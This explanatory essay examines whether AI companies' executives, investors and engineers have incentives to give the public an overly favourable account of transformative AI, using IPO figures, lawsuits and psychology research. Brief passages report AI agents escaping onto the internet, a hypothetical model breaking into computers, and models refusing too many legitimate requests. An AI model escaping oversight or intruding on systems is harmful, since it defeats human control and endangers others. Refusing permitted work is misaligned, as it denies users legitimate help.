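# Do AI developers' incentives produce a rosy picture of transformative AI, and how does that affect public understanding?

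## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. They are usually called frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The people who run, finance and staff these companies often discuss the technology in public, and they have money, jobs and influence that depend on what their listeners believe. Critics argue that these interests lead them to give too favourable an account of what AI will do and how safe it is, which leaves the public with a worse understanding of the subject.

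Some of the critics work in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate best known for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly", as Kumar reported in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* (2025). Hinton made an exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A year earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The companies also know a lot that outsiders don't about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conceded in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI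 companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists".

These people are well placed to judge, but their remarks don't settle much. Hinton was giving an impression, the letter is mostly about what companies don't disclose, and Amodei was writing about how statements come across rather than whether they are accurate. The argument has several parts, and each could be wrong on its own.

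### The speakers

Three groups matter most. Chief executives include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Venture investors, such as Peter Thiel of Founders Fund, buy stakes in young companies and profit if those stakes rise in value. Technical leaders are senior scientists and engineers, such as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer.

The argument applies to prominent commentators only so far as they gain from what others believe, and fame is a poor guide to whether they do. In *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, Bareis listed 19 prominent people who comment on chatbots, including executives and investors but also the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bareis adds that the companies, charitable foundations and worldviews of many people on the list are closely intertwined, so it can be hard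 to tell interested speakers from disinterested ones.

Ignoring everyone with a stake in AI would exclude some of the best-informed people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. A claim that looks inflated to outsiders may therefore rest on something the speaker recently observed.

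### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" owes much to a grant-making foundation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was giving the background to a decision by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky defined transformative AI roughly as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that farming or industry brought about. A second, more detailed definition gives three ways to qualify:

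- The AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- The AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- The AI is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

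This is a looser standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that excelled at a few branches of science but could do nothing else could be transformative without being AGI.

It is also a much bigger claim than it sounds. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

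In the economics paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), transformative AI instead arrives when human thinking is no longer essential to production, and growth then probably accelerates. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning among other things a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Karnofsky's first definition depends on AI's effects, but a model could meet Amodei's through its abilities alone, well before the economy looked any different.

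The vagueness of these definitions makes the argument harder to test. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to in practice, so an executive's prediction of transformative AI within three years is hard to prove wrong. The definitions also don't imply that the change would be good; Karnofsky's third route, for example, involves surveillance and weapons.

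### Claims about power, benefit and risk

It helps to separate three kinds of claims about AI. A capability claim is about how powerful AI is or how soon it will become more powerful. A benefit claim is about the good it does or will do. A risk claim is about the harm it does or could do, or how well its makers have that harm under control. A rosy picture is a public account whose benefit and risk claims are more favourable than the evidence or the speaker's own beliefs justify.

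Hype, by contrast, means exaggerated expectations of a technology, whether hopeful or fearful. In an invented example, the chief executive of an AI company tells a conference, "By next spring our model will do every office job better than a person, and I'm afraid most office workers will never work again." The company's own tests show that the model can finish about a third of ordinary office tasks without help, and nothing suggests that it will do much better by spring. The statement is hype because it greatly exaggerates the model's power, but it isn't rosy because it predicts that most office workers will permanently lose their work.

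Now Corvane's head of sales tells a town council that the model is only a drafting tool and couldn't hurt anyone, even though Corvane's testers have watched it break into other computers. This account is rosy but isn't hype, because it understates what the model can do.

Researchers often define AI hype only as exaggeration of what AI can do. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it as performance claims, capability narratives or system descriptions that lack rigorous support. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". Neither definition requires the exaggeration to be hopeful. Bareis's does, since it describes the staging of a "laudable" but exaggerated future, yet Bareis also says that talk of doomsday helped build excitement over chatbots. The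 distinction between exaggerated and hopeful claims matters in practice because AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, as lawmakers complained to Curi in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026). A warning of extinction can also serve as a sales pitch, as Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

### Lies, half-truths and silence

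People can create a rosy picture without lying. American securities law has a useful way of classifying how they do it, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and for years its offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap on sulfur in shipping fuel. When the company announced a drop in storage contracts, its share price fell by about 41%, and an investor sued.

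The court distinguished between false statements, half-truths and pure omissions. A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information, while in a pure omission the speaker says nothing. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells the parents a half-truth by saying "I had dessert" and commits a pure omission by not mentioning it. The court held that investors cannot sue over pure omissions under the anti-fraud rule at issue. However, half-truths and pure omissions can be hard to separate. Mann noted in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts* that the investors might still be able to rewrite their complaint as one about misleading statements.

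If Corvane's model failed two of 20 safety tests, saying "it passed every test" would be false, saying "it passed 18 safety tests" would be a half-truth, and publishing nothing about testing would be an omission. An outsider with the test results could expose the first two. Exposing the omission is harder, because the outsider must first learn that there were tests. Omission was the main worry of the signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter. An executive could also create a rosy picture through emphasis, by giving 100 accurate speeches and spending 95 of them on curing disease. Checking the speeches sentence by sentence would not reveal this.

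### Incentive and motive

An incentive comes from someone's circumstances, such as owning shares or needing to raise money by June, whereas a motive is their own reason for acting. Anyone with the right documents can establish the incentive, but they can usually only guess at the motive. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has an incentive to recommend surgery, but may recommend it only because the patient needs it.

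People constantly confuse the two when they talk about AI companies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* collected explanations for one run of bleak remarks by executives. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, attributed them to a mixture of fundraising, self-justification, audience engagement and ego. Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy, said that some executives attribute them to genuine concern. Bareis offers another explanation, that people who promote AI don't care whether what they say is true, and so aren't lying. That could be right about some of them, but a transcript isn't enough to tell, because the remarks would be the same under any of these explanations.

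The argument requires that speakers have an incentive and that the incentive changes what they say. This can happen to someone who is entirely sincere, so the argument does not depend on speakers' motives. Showing the incentive alone is not enough, because the fact that a person profits from a statement is a reason to check it, but the statement may still be true.

### The five premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this:

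1. Speakers gain when others believe favourable things about AI.
2. That gain changes what they say.
3. The resulting public record is rosier than the evidence, or than the speakers' own beliefs.
4. The public hears this account and believes it.
5. Public understanding is worse as a result.

The full conclusion needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole argument only about a 33% chance. But part of the argument can still be right if a later premise fails. For example, if the first three premises are true and the fourth is false, companies are painting a rosy picture that nobody believes.

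**Speakers gain from favourable beliefs.** This claim would be doubtful if what investors, customers and politicians think of AI did not affect executives' wealth, their companies' ability to raise money or the rules they face. It would also be doubtful if speakers gained just as much from gloomy beliefs. Which beliefs help them may depend on the audience, since Axios notes that describing AI as immensely powerful and even dangerous helps with fundraising but puts consumers off.

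**The gain changes what developers say.** One test of this premise compares developers with people who know as much but have nothing to gain. If both groups say the same things, the premise looks weak. Another test follows one person before they join a company, while they work there, and after they have left and sold their shares. If what they say stays the same, that would count against the premise, but this test could miss a selection effect. Hopeful people may be more likely to enter the business, so the public could hear from an unusually hopeful group even if no individual changed what they said.

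**The record is too rosy.** This premise can be tested against the evidence or against the speakers' own beliefs, and the two tests can disagree. On the first test, the premise fails if leaders' promises about benefits and safety have mostly come true, or if their errors lean towards pessimism. On the second, it fails if their private messages and internal documents match their public statements. A leader who sincerely believes an overoptimistic claim is too rosy by the first test but not by the second. For forecasts about the next decade, only the second test can be fully applied today, and the first is limited to checking how well the forecasts fit current knowledge.

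**The public hears it and believes it.** This premise needs separate evidence for hearing and for believing. It is false if most people seldom come across what AI executives say, or if they come across it all the time but discount it or come away expecting the opposite.

**Public understanding is worse as a result.** This causal claim is hard to establish because people also learn about AI from films, news reports, colleagues and their own use of it. Axios describes an average manager who treats AI mostly as a search engine and a help with emails, and doesn't understand the hype. If that manager underestimates AI, an executive's speech is an unlikely cause. The premise would lose support if people who hear a lot from AI companies understood AI as well as otherwise similar people who hear little. An experiment in which company messages didn't worsen people's understanding would be stronger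 evidence against it.

### Four parts of public understanding

"Public understanding" covers what people know about AI, what they expect of it, how they feel about it and whose word they trust. A rosy picture may affect some of these and not others. For example, someone might have no idea how a chatbot works, expect it to take their job within five years, dislike it intensely and believe nothing that a technology company tells them. The rosy picture hasn't made this person feel good about AI, but it might still have left them with a wrong idea of how well the safeguards work.

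"Worse" also means something different for each part. Knowledge is the easiest to judge, because a belief about what current systems can do is right or wrong. An expectation about 2035 can, for now, only be judged by how well it is supported. Feelings have no correct level, so we can only ask whether a person's worry or enthusiasm is roughly in proportion to the evidence. Trust is worse when it no longer matches how reliable a source is. People may believe a company that is misleading them, or they may have heard so much sales talk that they ignore the same company when it tells them something true.

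## What executives, investors and engineers gain or lose by what they say

The first premise is that speakers gain when others believe favourable things about AI. People who own part of an AI company presumably want everyone else to think well of its products. But AI companies need different things from different people, and a claim that pleases investors can alarm the town where the company wants to build a data centre.

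### Six audiences

The table is a rough guide to what each audience rewards and punishes.

| Audience | Claims that tend to help the company | Claims that tend to hurt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | The models will soon do far more paid work | Growth is slowing, or a government may restrict the product |
| Business customers | The model is reliable and saves money | It costs too much, or its safeguards block ordinary work |
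| Consumers | It makes daily life easier and is safe for children | It will take your job |
| Recruits | The work is important and the shares will rise | A rival has better models, or the company is reckless |
| Regulators | The company is careful, and the country needs it to compete | The company can't control its models |
| Voters | AI will bring cures and prosperity | AI will bring mass unemployment |

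Investors pay for profits that a company hasn't made yet, so they care a lot about capability claims. A model that can do a lawyer's job has a much larger market than one that can only edit a lawyer's emails. Investors also worry about slowing growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the quarter before, and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, described growth as the question for some investors. Danger seems to bother them less. During a public uproar over AI safety in September, several sources told Axios that Anthropic was still likely to go public in 2026 (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*). Anthropic went public in November.

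Business customers want a model that does the job cheaply, and they mostly encounter risk claims as safeguards, which can be a nuisance. After customers complained that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models refused too many legitimate requests, the company released versions that it said would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

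AI companies have often been oddly bad at promoting themselves to consumers. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* sums up their message as get on the train or get left behind. Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, contrasted this with Google's early advertisements, one of which showed a father writing messages to his daughter. That advertisement told a warm story about how the product helps a family, while the train message is closer to a threat.

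There is less evidence about recruits. Anthropic often uses stock options to attract staff, and an option is worth more to a candidate who expects the share price to rise, so recruiters gain from optimism about the company. Some candidates also care about safety and would turn down an employer they thought was careless. A company that wants to hire them has a reason to say that the risks are serious and that it is working hard to reduce them.

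Developers who describe their models as powerful can win favor with regulators or provoke restrictions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China. Developers can therefore benefit from describing American models as vital to national competition. But governments also restrict technology they consider dangerous. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its two leading models. Two investors told the Financial Times that this slowed the company's revenue growth that month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*.

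Voters matter because AI companies need data centres, which require land, electricity and local consent. CNBC counted 48 projects worth over $150 billion that were blocked or delayed in 2025. A $6 billion project in Missouri failed after voters removed half of the city council over it. A forecast of mass unemployment seems unlikely to help a company win over those voters.

### Where the audiences conflict

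If a chief executive says that the company's model will do most office work in three years, investors will take it as a revenue forecast, but office workers will also hear that they are likely to lose their jobs. The executive can't easily tell the two groups different things, because journalists report both versions. Workers' anger can also hurt investors. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the prospectus would discuss public hostility to AI companies.

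Regulators and business customers also want to hear different things about safety. Anthropic was reassuring customers by loosening its safeguards, while OpenAI was reassuring governments. OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities in that area at first. It also warned users that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it. Axios expected both companies to alternate between optimism and caution in public, because each had to persuade investors that its growth justified enormous spending and officials that it was being prudent.

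A company can avoid most of these conflicts by saying that AI is immensely powerful and could be dangerous, and that the company itself is the careful one. Investors like the power, regulators like the care, and a safety-minded recruit might want to join. The warning about AI isn't rosy at all, but the claim that the company controls the danger well is favourable and difficult for an outsider to check. So the incentives affect what a company says about the risks of AI in general quite differently from what it says about its own safeguards.

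### Executives

Executives gain most directly when they raise money. When a private company sells new shares, their price implies a valuation for the whole company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which exceeded OpenAI's for the first time (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The valuation included the new money, so the existing owners gave up about 6.7% of the company. If investors had valued it at half as much, the owners would have given up about 13.5% to raise the same amount.

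The next step was an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells its shares on a stock exchange. In August investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but by late October the figure was $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that the rocket and AI company SpaceX raised in June. Trading began on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at over $2 trillion, before falling back. Now that the shares trade publicly, a shift in what people believe about AI can change the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars within hours.

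OpenAI has not yet gone public. In May it was aiming for a listing in the autumn of 2026, but by late October observers expected one in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*). Its executives therefore have a strong reason to court investors over the coming year. They also have a reason to answer bad news quickly. After a report that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the company was meeting its objectives and described a "vertical wall of demand". That may well have been true, but a finance chief would also want investors to believe it before a listing.

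Executives at these companies have promised to spend so much that they can't stop raising money or finding customers. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of the agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand. The company isn't desperate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had $131 billion on hand before its IPO and brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But that $131 billion is less than a fifth of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers and investors who continue to believe in the product.

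Executives' personal stakes are harder to interpret. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that Anthropic's seven co-founders are billionaires who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge weakens the idea that they talk up AI to buy luxuries for themselves, but it doesn't remove the incentive, since the remaining 20% is still a fortune and people who plan to give money away usually want more to give.

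The founders are also unusually safe from angry shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose most of the board. Ordinary shareholders who disliked a gloomy speech by Dario Amodei could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote him out, as they might at a conventional company.

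### Investors

Investors have fewer audiences to please. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, said in an interview about a new book that the people building AI are so close to it that they "lose perspective", and he rejected the "doom and gloom" about jobs. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* pointed out that Pincus has invested in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Sam Altman endorsed the book. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI companies, has likewise argued that AI will create more opportunity than it destroys. Both men may be right, but they would also profit if employers, voters and other investors agreed with them.

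Venture fund managers have a particular reason to like bold forecasts, because a fund's profit can depend on a single company. For example, a fund might put $10 million into each of 20 young companies. If fifteen fail, four return what the fund paid, and one returns 30 times as much, the fund turns $200 million into $340 million. If the one big success also failed, the fund would be left with $40 million, an 80% loss. A forecast that AI will be a modest industry with steady margins is therefore useless to such a fund. It needs at least one company to become enormous, and it needs later investors to find this believable enough to pay more for the shares than it did.

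Some investments do succeed enormously. According to a headline that ran alongside *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Sound Ventures turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion, about 16 times as much. Investors who made bold claims about Anthropic a few years ago had good reason to, but so did investors who made equally bold claims about companies that no longer exist.

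Investors can also speak when the company can't. After Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO, securities rules limited what it could say about its finances. Six of its backers told the Financial Times that they expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, and one investor outlined a case for $3 trillion. The Next Web observed that every such number in circulation came from people who stood to gain from the listing. The offer price of $83 implied a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, well below what these backers had suggested, although the company's market value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day.

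Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and sells it computing power. Google owns about 14%, even though it competes with Anthropic. A Google executive who praises AI in general therefore helps both Google's own products and its investment in a competitor.

Investors don't always want high prices. A fund that hopes to buy into a company next month would prefer to pay less and might gain from some pessimism. After it buys, it wants the price to rise. It therefore helps to know whether an investor making a forecast already owns the shares.

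### Engineers and researchers

The people who build the models now own a large amount of equity. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average. At the offer price of $83, the options and awards were together worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars, spread over a workforce of about 5,300. Fore put the average at over $40 million per employee, but the equity is unevenly distributed. By the estimates that Fore and Cameron reported, between 400 and 600 early employees hold $100 million or more each, so a recent hire probably has far less than the average.

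Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $2.9 billion to these holdings, an average of more than $500,000 per employee. Most of their value still depends on what people come to think of Anthropic, because staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day.

An engineer who owns shares gains little by saying nice things about AI, because the gain depends on how much the statement moves the share price, and an engineer can hardly move it. If an engineer with $40 million in shares writes a cheerful blog post that raises the price by one hundredth of one percent, an astonishingly large effect for one post, the engineer gains $4,000. A chief executive whose interview raises the price by 1% adds many billions of dollars to the company's value and a large sum to any personal stake.

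For most technical staff, the bigger incentives probably concern their careers. An engineer who publicly says that the company's safeguards are poor could lose a promotion, access to interesting projects or the job itself, and other AI companies might be reluctant to hire a critic. An engineer who stays quiet avoids these risks. These pressures discourage bad news far more than they encourage praise, so they would tend to produce omissions.

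Great wealth can also make it easier to speak out. Somebody who has sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign, hire a lawyer and speak freely for the rest of their life. An employee whose fortune is in unsold shares, or who must stay two more years to receive them, is less free. It would be interesting to see whether Anthropic's staff become more outspoken as they sell.

### What candour costs

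Speaking frankly about AI's dangers can bring political trouble. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Donald Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic is also fighting the Pentagon in court for labelling it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic has said could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue. Companies quarrel with governments for many reasons, and the timing doesn't prove that Amodei's warnings caused any of this. Still, a rival's chief executive who saw it happen could reasonably decide to talk about AI's potential benefits, such as curing cancer, instead of its dangers.

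The warnings can also turn up in court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, arguing that this breaks California's law against unfair business practices and creates a public nuisance (a harm to public health or the enjoyment of property).

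The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the defendants' own words. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a statement Anthropic had made two days earlier, in an amendment to its IPO filing, that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Near the start of the complaint, the plaintiffs summarize the defendants' warnings in general terms and agree with them, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

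Keeping quiet wouldn't have helped the defendants much, though a lawyer reading this might advise it. Meta is a defendant too, even though the plaintiffs' quotation from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is a fairly mild one about "many important concerns". The plaintiffs also rely on incidents that discretion wouldn't have undone, such as the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents onto the internet in July. Investors don't appear to have been very frightened by the suit, since Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price a week later.

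Supporting caution carries its own legal risk. Some chief executives have called for slower development so that safety work can catch up (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). In September, plaintiffs brought an antitrust suit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division had illegally coordinated to slow AI down (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Within the same two months, a different group of plaintiffs sued these companies for moving too fast.

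### What optimism costs

Customers eventually find out whether a product works, and a business that buys subscriptions because of a speech and then sees no savings will be harder to persuade next year. The Next Web cited payments data suggesting that American businesses were reaching their limits on AI spending and that many were moving to cheaper models. Some had stopped telling employees to use AI as much as possible.

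Being wrong in public is also embarrassing, even when the forecast was gloomy. Altman has admitted that OpenAI's leaders were "pretty wrong" about AI's effect on white-collar work. But any benefits a company gained from a bold forecast in the meantime may offset the embarrassment, and OpenAI is still preparing for what could be a record-breaking IPO.

Reassurance about safety can lead to lawsuits, just as warnings can. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Once a company is listed on the stock market, shareholders can also sue over false statements and half-truths if the share price falls when the truth comes out.

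These losses tend to come later than the gains, and sometimes fall on different people. Some of Anthropic's existing shareholders sold stock in the IPO, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reported that the seven co-founders realised nearly $2 billion. If the company disappoints in 2028, whoever bought those shares will bear the losses on them.

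### The net pull

The first premise is true of claims about AI's benefits. All six audiences like to hear that AI will do a lot of good, and the main penalty for exaggerating is that customers may be disappointed later. It's also true of claims about a company's own safeguards, at least until something goes wrong. Regulators, customers, recruits and voters would all think less of a company that admitted it couldn't control its models. Lawsuits like Florida's discourage exaggeration, but they are slow and their outcome is uncertain.

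The premise that incentives favor optimism is much weaker for claims about the dangers of AI in general. Warnings upset voters and the White House, but companies have raised record sums while issuing them, and they may appeal to safety-minded recruits and some regulators. An executive at a company with a reputation for caution could plausibly gain from sounding worried. Investors strongly reward claims about AI's capabilities, but those claims can make the picture more alarming as easily as more hopeful.

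Executives who are about to raise money have the strongest incentive to paint a rosy picture, because they have a lot to gain and people listen to them. At the moment, that describes OpenAI's leaders better than Anthropic's. Venture investors who already own shares have a simpler incentive. They usually don't have to negotiate with regulators or keep a workforce happy, and they have little reason to discuss problems. Engineers own a lot of stock but have little individual influence on its price, so their incentive is mainly to avoid criticising their employer.

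## How incentives turn into optimistic statements

The second premise is that speakers' incentives change what they say. This could happen in at least four ways. Executives may deliberately pick a favourable message. Optimists may be more likely than pessimists to found and join AI companies. People paid to persuade others may also persuade themselves. And a company may keep its gloomier findings and employees out of public view.

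### Choosing the message

A chief executive might privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and tell an interviewer, "There are real risks, and we take them very seriously." The statement is true, but a listener could not infer the 15% estimate from it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios reproduced the post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, their public claims about risk are rosier than their beliefs.

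A company can also say one thing in speeches and another through its lobbyists. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, accused tech companies of doing this for years. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he gave the example of OpenAI trying to weaken or block plans in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company can have decent reasons to oppose a particular audit bill, so the lobbying doesn't prove that its public concern is fake.

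People may also soften their language about AI for reasons other than money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, said that talk of super-AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Someone might therefore deliberately tone down a warning so that politicians will listen.

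AI leaders keep publishing their fears, which is stronger evidence against the idea that they hide them. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He probably wouldn't have written that if he wanted to reassure people. People at AI companies probably do soften some of what they say, but the most direct evidence here is one departing employee's description of unnamed colleagues.

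### Who joins and who leaves

In early 2025 AI companies and academics disagreed sharply about how close human-level AI was. Altman said that systems pointing to artificial general intelligence were "coming into view", while more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested to Barfield that the disagreement might simply reflect how people choose careers, because someone who is very optimistic about current techniques is more likely to join a company that is investing heavily in them.

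Selection can produce a large bias from honest opinions. Suppose many people forecast how well a technology will turn out. The true value is 0, and the forecasts scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. On average, the group is exactly right. But only people whose forecast exceeds 1 think it's worth starting a company.

About 16% of people have a forecast that high. To find their average forecast, divide the height of the bell curve at 1 by the share of people above 1:

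0.242 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 1.5

The other 84% have an average forecast of about −0.3, but they aren't running AI companies, and reporters seldom call them. A journalist who interviewed every founder would conclude that the technology would do extremely well, even though each founder had given an honest forecast. They became founders because their forecasts were too high. The effect is stronger for riskier ventures. If people start a company only when their forecast exceeds 2, about 2% of them do, and their average forecast is about 2.4.

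Real entrepreneurs do seem unusually hopeful. In a survey of 2,994 of them, published in 1988 by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg, some 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third thought success was certain. Respondents gave much lower odds to other businesses like theirs. Because they already owned businesses, the survey can't show whether they were hopeful before they started or became so afterwards. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo came closer to an answer in a 1999 experiment, in which participants chose whether to enter a market with limited room. Some knew when they signed up that their earnings would depend on their skill at trivia. So many of these volunteers entered that they tended to lose money, apparently because they forgot that the others also thought they were good at trivia.

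Selection explains why AI companies expect AI to be powerful much better than it explains why they would paint a rosy picture of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about people who think the techniques are powerful, and a person can think that and be terrified. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Selection at Anthropic may have favoured unusually worried people, though that has become less certain as the company has grown to more than 5,000 people. Former employees and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

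A team can also become more optimistic on average, without anyone changing their mind, if its most worried members quit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained that August. He thought they had given up individually rather than left as a group. But worried employees don't always leave the industry. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, complained when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic.

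The worked example is also set up so that the founders are wrong. Real founders may have high expectations because they noticed something that other people missed. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. That looks more like what the companies were predicting in 2025 than what most academics expected. Selection is a reason to expect bias, but knowing who works at the companies isn't enough to tell how much of their optimism is bias.

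### Persuading oneself

A motivated belief is a sincere belief that someone holds partly because it is pleasant or profitable. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who believes their own sales pitch isn't lying, so listeners have no lie to detect.

Two economists, van der Weele and Schwardmann, tested this idea in experiments they describe in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*. They had people bet on their own test results to find out what they truly believed. In the main experiment, 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before any persuading began, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group.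 Participants did best financially by answering honestly.

Participants who expected to persuade others put their chance of being in the top two of their group of four at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The correct average is 50%, so both were overconfident, but expecting to persuade others made people more so. The difference loses statistical significance if one unusually modest participant is left out, but a second experiment with 400 people found a bigger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

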